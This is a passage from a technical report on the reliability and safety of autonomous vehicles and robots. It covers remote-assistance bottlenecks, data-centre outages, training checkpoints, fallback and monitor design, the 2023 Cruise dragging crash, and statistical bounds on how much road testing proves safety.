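The number of remote staff probably matters more here than their location. Waymo has some agents in the Philippines, which worried a San Francisco supervisor at a hearing in March 2026. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for US agents. That difference is trivial for a vehicle that has waited ten minutes for an answer, and staff in another country don't lose power when San Francisco does. The delay could matter more when a scene is changing quickly, and local knowledge is a separate concern.

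### Waymo's fix and what it leaves out

Waymo made two main changes. A sudden rise in remote assistance requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so the company can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its vehicles more information and reduces requests. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that vehicles in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

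This is a sensible approach because it cuts demand when demand is highest, but it also removes a human check from some difficult crossings. Whether that is a loss depends on how often the agents' answers prevented a mistake. If they nearly always confirmed what the vehicle was about to do, the check mostly caused delay. An agent can also turn a correct stop into a violation, as happened in the school bus case in Austin.

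The changes are quite specific to dark signals, but other events can also strand many vehicles at once. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November after vehicles stopped on flooded streets. Neither report blames a shortage of remote staff, so these were not repeats of the blackout. Still, a company that responds to each event by writing a new rule will be unprepared for the next kind of event.

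The delivery company could instead set a limit on the queue, whatever its cause. Its vehicles normally send about 17 requests every ten minutes. If the company counted requests in ten-minute periods and set an alarm to go off at 30, random variation would cause roughly one false alarm a week. In the blackout example, the alarm would go off within about three minutes. The company would then stop sending vehicles into the area, and any vehicle that had waited two minutes would move to the nearest safe place it could reach without help.

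### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centres. The zones have separate power supplies and are far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. A customer that keeps copies of its data and software in several zones can normally keep running if one fails, although a whole region can also fail.

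In March 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon reported in status updates that two facilities in the Emirates were hit directly, impairing two of that region's three zones, and that a nearby strike damaged one facility in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and water from fire suppression damaged equipment. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

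Amazon designs its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the damage in the Emirates exceeded that. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of service in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two are out together is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. Adding a 1 in 10,000 weekly chance of an attack that disables two zones would make the total risk more than 30 times higher. Separate power supplies don't reduce that added risk, because an attacker can choose two targets on the same day.

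The zones that survive a failure also need enough spare capacity to take over the lost work. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, each of the other two has to carry one and a half times its usual load. If two fail, the last one has to carry three times its usual load. A company that wants to survive the loss of two zones within one region must leave two-thirds of its capacity idle in normal times.

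A second region far away avoids this dependence on one place, but the company has to keep the copies there up to date, and any orders that haven't reached them are lost in the switch. Laws that require data to stay in the country can rule out the safest locations. Customers who wait until a disaster to rent machines elsewhere will compete for them with everyone else who is leaving, which could be especially difficult for AI services that need scarce graphics processors.

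The strikes' effect on AI services is hard to determine because companies seldom publish where each model runs, and a chatbot that fails on the day of a strike may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a surge of users. Evidence of an effect would have to come from a service's operator, with a record of which zone the service was using and whether it had a copy elsewhere.

Losing a region should be inconvenient but not dangerous for the delivery fleet, because the software that steers and brakes runs on the vehicles. Each vehicle should also carry the map and addresses it needs to finish its current delivery. The company could then run dispatch in one region with a reserved standby in another, because an extra tenth of a second of delay makes no difference when assigning a parcel to a vehicle.

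### Interruptions in long training runs

A single failure can stop a large training job, because thousands of processors work on the same calculation. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors, or about one every three hours. It attributed roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

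Operators limit the loss by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, from which the job can restart. Saving too often wastes time on saving, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Let C be the time to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures, and T the working time between checkpoints. The job spends about C/T of its time saving. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and wastes T/2 of work, so repeated work takes up about T/(2M). The total share of time lost is

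C/T + T/(2M).

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which means −C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so

T = √(2CM).

If a checkpoint takes one minute and stops the work, Meta's failure rate gives √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

| Time between checkpoints | Share of time lost |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 21% |
| 19 minutes | 10% |
| 60 minutes | 18% |

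The formula leaves out restart time. At this failure rate, a ten-minute restart wastes another 5 percent of the job's time, however often the job saves. The formula also holds only if every failure is noticed at once. Silent errors are not, so a checkpoint can preserve them.

Meta's figures are two years old, and larger jobs should fail more often. At Meta's failure rate per processor, a job on 100,000 processors would stop about every 30 minutes. If each checkpoint took one minute to save, the best interval between checkpoints would be about 8 minutes, and the job would lose 26 percent of its time. Cutting the save time to five seconds would reduce the loss to 7 or 8 percent. Newer hardware may fail less often, and some systems can replace a failed machine without stopping the others, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for any current job.

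Saving a checkpoint can disturb the power supply. Meta reported that when all the processors pause together, for example to wait for a checkpoint to finish saving, the data centre's power use can change by tens of megawatts at once.

Checkpoints stored in the same building as the processors protect against a broken processor but not against a drone strike. An operator could save a checkpoint locally every 19 minutes and send one copy a day to a distant region. If the building were lost, the operator would have to find enough processors elsewhere and repeat at most about a day of work.

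### Rehearsing an outage

Backup plans tend to have flaws that nobody notices until the plans are needed. The standby region may have an old map, or the person who can suspend the service may be on a plane. San Francisco wants the regulator to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, and to make companies test them with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where agencies request it, on the road. Koopman goes further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), saying that regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake.

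California has adopted some requirements of this kind. According to KQED, a 2024 law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. A newer law, SB 1246, covers notice to local governments during system-wide failures and technicians who can go to incidents. Most of its requirements take effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A fast hotline would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but someone would still have had to move the vehicle.

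The delivery company could rehearse a blackout in stages:

1. Simulate 100 vehicles and four remote staff at 5 pm, with every signal in one district dark. Count how many vehicles stop in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, and repeat with slower answers until the plan fails.
2. Early on a quiet Sunday, have staff stop answering ten real vehicles for ten minutes, with a crew near each one. A vehicle passes if it gets out of the way without help.
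3. Switch dispatch to the distant region during normal service, and keep it there for a full day to find out whether the standby can carry the load.
4. Close the depot for an evening without warning the dispatchers. Vehicles should have enough charge left to wait in traffic for two hours and still reach a parking space.
5. Ask the fire department to call the hotline in the middle of the exercise and request that a particular vehicle be moved. Time how long it takes until the road is clear.

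The third exercise will probably cause some late deliveries, so the company may be tempted to skip it. But the company can schedule the exercise, unlike a real outage, for a day when late parcels matter least.

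## Designing backups and safe stops

A delivery vehicle may need to get off the road without help when one of its parts fails, as it would in a blackout. Depending on its design, it can stop, keep driving with reduced ability, or keep driving normally by using a backup. Stopping requires the least equipment and driving normally requires the most, such as a second steering motor. The extra equipment can also break.

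Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, combined these responses in a five-level scale. Cruise (2024) published the scale in a filing with a California regulator about a crash the previous year:

| Level | What is wrong | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, with tighter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
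| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a backup system and steers out of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Levels 3 to 5 end in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. The name is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the industry's definition does not require the risk to be minimal. A vehicle parked just past a blind bend is stable and stopped, but the next driver may hit it. Cruise's scale also ranks failures by how well the vehicle can still drive, which doesn't determine where stopping would do the least harm.

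### Stopping an arm, a car and a humanoid

A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely at any moment, because brakes hold its joints when the power goes off. Stopping can be dangerous when the arm is touching something, because it might drop a heavy part or keep a trapped hand pinned.

The main safety standard for these robots is ISO 10218, and ISO (2025) published the third edition of Part 1 in February 2025. The new edition adds a "normal stop" for routine use. IBF Solutions explains that this stop should not, for example, release the load unintentionally, and that it should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. IDEC says the new edition also includes a mandatory annex on how well those functions must perform.

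A car stopped at the kerb is mostly a nuisance, but in a fast lane or on a railway crossing it is a serious danger. The car therefore needs enough backup steering and braking to reach a safer place to stop, which might take 30 seconds.

A walking humanoid may fall if it loses power, so an emergency stop that cuts the power could drop the robot onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A safer fallback might be for the robot to use a reserve battery to crouch or sit down, with people kept out of reach until it has finished. IEEE (2025) reports that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when still. According to BSI, no existing standard fully covers balancing robots in factories. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings.

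ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap, but it is not finished. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft out for consultation. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier with a seat in the working group, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in about mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid carrying parcels along a pavement.

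### Two channels with a shared cause

Suppose a vehicle has two brake controllers, either of which can stop it, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But some causes can disable both, such as a shared power supply, a flooded compartment or a bad software update. Let p be the chance that one channel fails on demand and β the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause. The chance that both fail is

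βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared causes, so they are also where improvements help most:

| Design | Complete failure, once in |
|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared causes | 1,000,000 demands |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 20,000 demands |
| Three channels, the same 5% shared by all | 20,000 demands |
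| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 91,000 demands |
| Two channels, each ten times more reliable, 5% shared | 200,000 demands |

The same correction applies to the fault tree for missed pedestrians. If 5 percent of the camera and lidar misses have a shared cause, both sensors would miss about 56 of the 1.1 million crossing pedestrians the fleet encounters each year, rather than one.

A backup can also fail unnoticed before anyone needs it. Suppose a backup steering motor fails at a constant rate of 0.0002 per hour of service. The chance that it fails during a 30-second pull-over is about 1 in 600,000. But if the workshop checks it once a year, after 3,650 hours of service, it will be broken 29 percent of that time on average. Checking it before each ten-hour shift reduces that to 0.1 percent.

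Engineers can make a primary system and its backup less likely to fail from the same cause by building them differently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* cites the 2003 North American blackout as a case in which backup systems lacked this diversity and failed in the same way as the primary ones.

### Why separately built models make the same mistakes

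Different teams can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. After a million tests, they rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* reports that diversity in conventional software can help a lot, but usually much less than it would if failures were independent.

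One reason is that some inputs are hard for every detector. Suppose 1 percent of pedestrians are hard to see, for example because they wear dark clothes at night. Two detectors each miss one in ten of these people and nobody else, so each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if the detectors miss hard-to-see people independently of each other, both miss the same person with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 expected if their failures were independent across all pedestrians.

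Neural networks trained on similar data tend to make the same errors because their training data has the same gaps. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks to classify small pictures. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail together. Separate training data reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. The researchers could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate.

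Gottschalk and colleagues also derive a formula nearly the same as the one above, with the correlation in place of β. At a correlation of 0.6, two detectors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss about 1 in 1,700, so adding the second would hardly help. This is an illustration rather than an estimate for real vehicles, because the networks in the experiment got 9 to 34 percent of pictures wrong, far more than 1 in 1,000.

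Newer results from a driving simulator are more encouraging about combining detectors of different designs. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured the average share of detections in an image that at least one version got right. One detector with one camera scored 0.806. Giving that detector four more cameras raised the score to 0.903, while adding one detector of a different design instead raised it to 0.904. Pairs of detectors from the same family scored about 0.85, compared with 0.93 for the best mixed pair.

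But a high score means only that at least one detector is right. Both detectors in the best mixed pair were right on only 68 percent of detections, so the vehicle would often have to choose between them. Voting also cannot recover an object that every detector misses.

Robots that plan with language models have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A legal quiz is very different from a robotics task, but the result shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone.

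### A simple controller that can take over

Another option is a backup that does much less than the main system. In a simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches control to a simple one when safety is at risk. This is a form of runtime assurance, the practice of checking a system while it operates and limiting or replacing its commands when necessary.

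In the delivery vehicle, the learned planner might propose an acceleration ten times a second. The monitor calculates where the vehicle would be after following that command for a tenth of a second, and whether the simple controller could still stop it short of any obstacle from there. The monitor passes the command on if the vehicle could still stop; otherwise, the simple controller brakes. Engineers can then verify the monitor, the simple controller and the switch without proving anything about the planner.

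This protection depends heavily on where the monitor gets its information. If it uses the planner's list of objects, neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from that list. The monitor could instead check the lidar data for anything solid without classifying it, but it would then brake for some harmless things, such as a drifting plastic bag. It also needs a rule for when to give control back, because switching controllers several times a second could itself be dangerous.

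### A braking rule from a control barrier function

A control barrier function tells the monitor how strongly to intervene. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the machine has safety margin left and zero at the edge of safety. The monitor then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it can never fall below h₀ exp(−αt), so it stays positive.

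For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest braking available. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), so a natural choice is

h = d − v²/(2b).

If the vehicle accelerates at u, with braking as a negative number, then d changes at the rate −v and v changes at the rate u. This gives dh/dt = −v − vu/b. Substituting it into the condition and solving for u gives

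u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

Take a speed of 10 metres per second (22 miles an hour), maximum braking of 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second. The stopping distance is 10 metres.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Command allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | Accelerate at up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | Hold speed or slow down |
| 15 m | 5 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 10 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The planner is unrestricted when the road is clear and becomes gradually more restricted as the obstacle gets closer. With a smaller α, the vehicle brakes earlier and more gently.

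The guarantee holds only if the numbers are right. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the true stopping distance is 20 metres. A rule that assumes 5 m/s² would let the vehicle keep its speed when an obstacle is 20 metres away, and an instant later it could no longer stop in time. The vehicle can also fail to stop in time if a distance measurement is late or wrong, or if a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead. Engineers therefore add margins for delay, grip and movement, which make the vehicle slower.

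### Detecting unfamiliar input

A vehicle could also switch to a fallback when the scene differs too much from the model's training data. A detector of unfamiliar input gives each image a score for how strange it is and raises an alarm above a threshold. There are several ways to calculate the score:

- **Low confidence:** if the model's most likely answer is "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.48, the score is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.
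- **Distance:** the network turns each image into a list of internal values, and the detector measures how far these lie from the values for training images.
- **Reconstruction:** another network, trained on familiar images, compresses the image and redraws it. A poor copy suggests something new.

The confidence score takes little compute, but it misses mistakes that the model makes confidently. A second network may not catch them either. When Gottschalk and colleagues grouped pictures by how uncertain their networks were, the networks' errors had correlations of at least 0.94 in the most certain quarter, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 in the most uncertain eighth.

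Researchers usually evaluate these detectors on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The result depends on which unfamiliar images they use. For a detector trained on city streets, a photograph of a kitchen is easier to flag than one of a street with an overturned lorry.

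A good AUROC can still leave the company with too many alarms, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose the fleet meets 100,000 scenes a day, of which 100 are truly unfamiliar:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar scenes caught | Familiar scenes flagged | Missed warnings a day | Needless alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 20 | 999 |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 |

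At the low threshold, only about 1 alarm in 50 is real. If each alarm stopped a vehicle until remote staff had spent a minute on it, the false alarms alone would keep more than eight people busy all day. It makes more sense for vehicles to slow down at a low threshold and stop only at a high one. An unfamiliar scene also isn't always dangerous, since the model may handle a bus in a new colour well.

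Some robotics research tries to predict failure rather than detect unfamiliar situations. Sentinel, presented by Agia and colleagues in 2024, combines two checks on a robot that handles objects. One looks for erratic changes in the robot's planned movements, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Together they caught 18 percent more failures than either check alone. In 2025, Gu and colleagues trained a detector called SAFE on the internal values of vision-language-action models during successful and failed attempts, and it also worked on tasks outside its training. Predicting task failure is useful, but it is not the same as predicting that a robot will hurt someone.

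### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A fallback can make an accident worse, even when every part works as designed. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
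| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles an hour and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Slipping wheels put it in a degraded state, which orders a stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour |

The robotaxi pulled over because its collision detection system misclassified the collision as a side impact. The system used recent lidar tracking to locate the impact, but just before the collision, only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of those lidars. The robotaxi was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop after a side impact of this kind, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from detecting this.

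Exponent found that no hardware or software fault contributed, and concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the system never identified them as a person's. Koopman notes that without the wheel slip, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to command braking almost the instant she landed in its lane, and thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the system should have recognised the danger earlier, because it was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan on paths that were about to cross.

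Exponent's analysis accompanied a report by a law firm whose clients, as Stanford CIS points out, included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible, which is a good reason to be careful with the finding that the first impact may have been unavoidable. The findings on the pull-over are easier to trust because they are damaging to the company that paid for them.

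They are also consistent with Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the vehicles could pull over after a collision when they should stay where they were. Cruise told the agency that the robotaxi would have remained stationary with the new software.

### A hazard analysis for the fallback

Cruise had designed the pull-over to make its vehicles safer by moving them out of traffic. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged such designs. The four questions that STPA asks about a brake command work just as well for a command to pull over:

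| Problem with the pull-over command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The vehicle stays in a fast lane after a light scrape |
| Given when it should not be | The vehicle moves with somebody underneath |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The vehicle moves before anybody has checked the cameras |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The vehicle stops across a junction, or keeps going when something is dragging |

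To work out how the second problem could arise, an engineer has to ask how the vehicle detects whether anyone is underneath. Cruise's vehicle failed to detect the pedestrian because it relied on the tracking that had just lost them, in an area that some of its sensors could not see. This is a common-cause failure between the main system and its fallback, because the event that triggers the fallback can also spoil the information the fallback uses. A hazard analysis of normal driving could easily miss it, since nobody is normally under the vehicle.

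A reasonable rule for the delivery fleet is that a vehicle stays still after any contact with something that might be a person, until a human has accounted for everyone nearby. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the vehicle was already moving by then.

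Vehicles that wait after a collision can block traffic, as the stalled vehicles in the San Francisco blackout did, but collisions rarely happen to hundreds of vehicles at once. If a fleet had 20 such collisions a year and each blocked a lane for five minutes, the blockages would total 100 minutes a year. Staying put can also be the wrong choice, such as on a railway crossing or next to a fire, so the rule needs a few exceptions, each with its own analysis.

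The company should test the fallback on a closed track with a dummy lying partly under the vehicle, a wrong lane edge in the map, and the remote connection switched off. The vehicle passes only if it stays still with all three problems present.

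## Working out how much testing is enough

Suppose a delivery vehicle passes all 20 runs of a test with a dummy lying under it. If it fails with probability p on each run, it passes all 20 with probability (1 − p)²⁰. This is 5 percent when p is about 0.14, so a vehicle that would drag somebody one time in seven could still pass every run.

### What a clean record allows

The same reasoning works for miles. If serious failures occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is exp(−λn). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for λ gives

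λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the zero-failure bound at 95 percent confidence. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in this much testing would be less than 5 percent.

After a year without a serious injury, the delivery company has driven 3.65 million miles and can claim a rate of at most 0.82 serious injuries per million miles, which would still allow three a year. A period of any length without failures can never rule out three failures in the next period of the same length.

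The bound also assumes that next year's driving resembles last year's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the testing must use the same version of the software. If the company updates its vehicles every three months, each version covers only about 0.9 million miles, and the bound rises to 3.3 per million. To use evidence from the previous version, the company must separately argue that the update made nothing worse.

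### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, applied this calculation to deaths. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless vehicle is no worse, it would have to cover

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that 100 vehicles driving day and night would need more than 12 years. The delivery fleet, at 3.65 million miles a year, would need 75.

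A vehicle that is safer than a human driver could also fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A vehicle exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. One that was twice as safe would have a 22 percent chance, and one that was ten times as safe would have a 74 percent chance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only showing that it is below some limit, would require enough driving to record about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

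When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Waymo alone now reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. A fleet of 10,000 delivery vehicles could cover 275 million miles in nine months, but the company would first have to put 10,000 vehicles of unproven safety on public streets, so those miles couldn't help it decide whether to launch. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

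### Tesla's record of no injuries

Injuries are more common than deaths, so a clean record is more informative about injury rates. In October 2026, Tesla reported that its robotaxis had driven 3.11 million miles without a supervisor in the car and had injured no one. The zero-failure bound is 3 ÷ 3.11, so the true rate could still be almost one injury crash per million miles.

Whether that is good depends on the comparison. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives Tesla's own estimates of what human drivers would have caused over the same distance, which make it possible to work out how much each zero is worth:

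| Outcome | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance that they would also have had none | Highest robotaxi rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 9.1 | 0.01% | A third of the human rate |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% | Three-quarters of the human rate |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% | Nearly six times the human rate |

If Tesla's estimates are right, the record is strong evidence that its robotaxis cause fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets. But it is almost no evidence that they hit fewer pedestrians and cyclists, since human drivers would probably have hit none either.

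The estimates are a weak point, though. According to Tesla Mag, Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded case, another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. Tesla's rule is a defensible way to count harm the robotaxi caused, but the comparison with human drivers is fair only if the human figures leave out similar crashes.

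The evidence for harder conditions is also weaker than the total suggests. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain, too few to rule out a rate as high as 27 injury crashes per million miles. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI and then edited, points out that the total leaves out miles with safety monitors and test vehicles with steering wheels. Two crashes of those test vehicles in September involved minor injuries. AutoGuide also says the driverless service runs only on low-speed surface streets, so its record doesn't show how safe it would be on highways.

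Tesla had made a weaker claim in July, reported in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At Tesla's estimated human rate, human drivers would average about one injury crash over that distance and would have none a third of the time, so even a record of no injuries would have been weak evidence of safety. By December, Tesla was claiming 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving, and the formula can't be applied to the figure without knowing that.

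### Butler and Finelli's argument

Aircraft designers face a much stricter target, commonly no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for a critical flight system. Under the zero-failure bound, showing that a system meets it takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers running continuously.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. A reliability growth model, for example, records the time between failures as programmers fix bugs and extrapolates the improvement. But at such low failure rates, the extrapolation runs far beyond the data, and the last fix may have introduced a new bug.

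Another approach is to run two separately written programs. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. That figure depends on the failures being independent. Checking independence directly means looking for joint failures, which takes as much testing as the original target did. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 student programs had already given good reason to doubt that such failures are independent.

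The target for driving is less demanding. At the delivery fleet's average of 10 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about one per 9 million hours, which is roughly a hundred times easier to demonstrate than the aviation target but still far beyond what 100 vehicles could demonstrate. Butler and Finelli's argument seems right about what testing can show by itself, but a vehicle can be judged on other evidence as well as its mileage.

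### Combining miles with prior confidence

Bayesian inference lets an assessor start with a belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) stresses that the resulting confidence means something different from RAND's. For a Bayesian assessor, 95 percent confidence means a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the limit, given the evidence and the starting belief. RAND's figure describes how rarely a vehicle with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test.

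Bayesian inference normally needs a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has one. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, an engineer might reasonably say "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" some value, but could not defend much more. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from this partial statement. Of all the priors that fit it, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

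Say the assessor has confidence θ that the death rate is no more than ε, and wants to show that it is no more than p, a higher limit. With no deaths in the test, the most pessimistic prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence after n clean miles is then

θ exp(−εn) ÷ [θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn)].

Let p be the human rate and ε a tenth of it. These are the distances needed to reach 95 percent confidence that the vehicle is no worse than a human driver:

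| Prior confidence that it is ten times safer | Miles without a death | Years for the delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million | 82 |
| 80% | 159 million | 44 |
| 90% | 76 million | 21 |
| 94% | 20 million | 5 |

In the last row, the miles raised the assessor's confidence from 94 to 95 percent. The rest came from the hazard analysis, the hardware tests and other evidence, so a regulator should spend more time on that evidence than on the mileage. A sceptic who starts at 50 percent confidence needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock asked for.

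If a death occurs during the test, the assessor also has to state the lowest rate they consider possible. Otherwise, under the most pessimistic prior, the favourable cases would all have a rate of zero, which one death rules out. With a floor of one hundredth of the human rate and 90 percent prior confidence, a single death raises the required testing from 76 million miles to nearly 500 million.

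Test miles may also be less independent than the formula assumes, for example if the fleet drives the same streets every day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor state some doubt about independence. It finds that without enough confidence at the start, a long run of successes can eventually lower confidence that the system is reliable enough. This can happen because failures may come in clusters, in which case a long run without failures may only mean that the test has not yet reached a cluster.

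*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* is fairly hopeful that high prior confidence could make the required amount of testing feasible. One of the researchers behind the method sounds more cautious in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025. He calls the method more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, because nobody develops a vehicle without precautions, but adds that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

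### Testing the situations that matter

Most miles are uneventful, so a company can learn faster by staging difficult situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles. If the vehicle stops in all 300 of 300 staged trials, the zero-failure bound on its failure probability is 1 percent. This kind of failure then happens at most once per million miles. Showing the same thing on the road would take 3 million miles without such a failure.

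The saving depends on knowing how often the situation arises and on staging it realistically, with the usual mix of speeds, clothing and light. The saving also applies only to that situation. Passing every scenario in a company's catalogue doesn't show how the system would handle scenarios missing from it.

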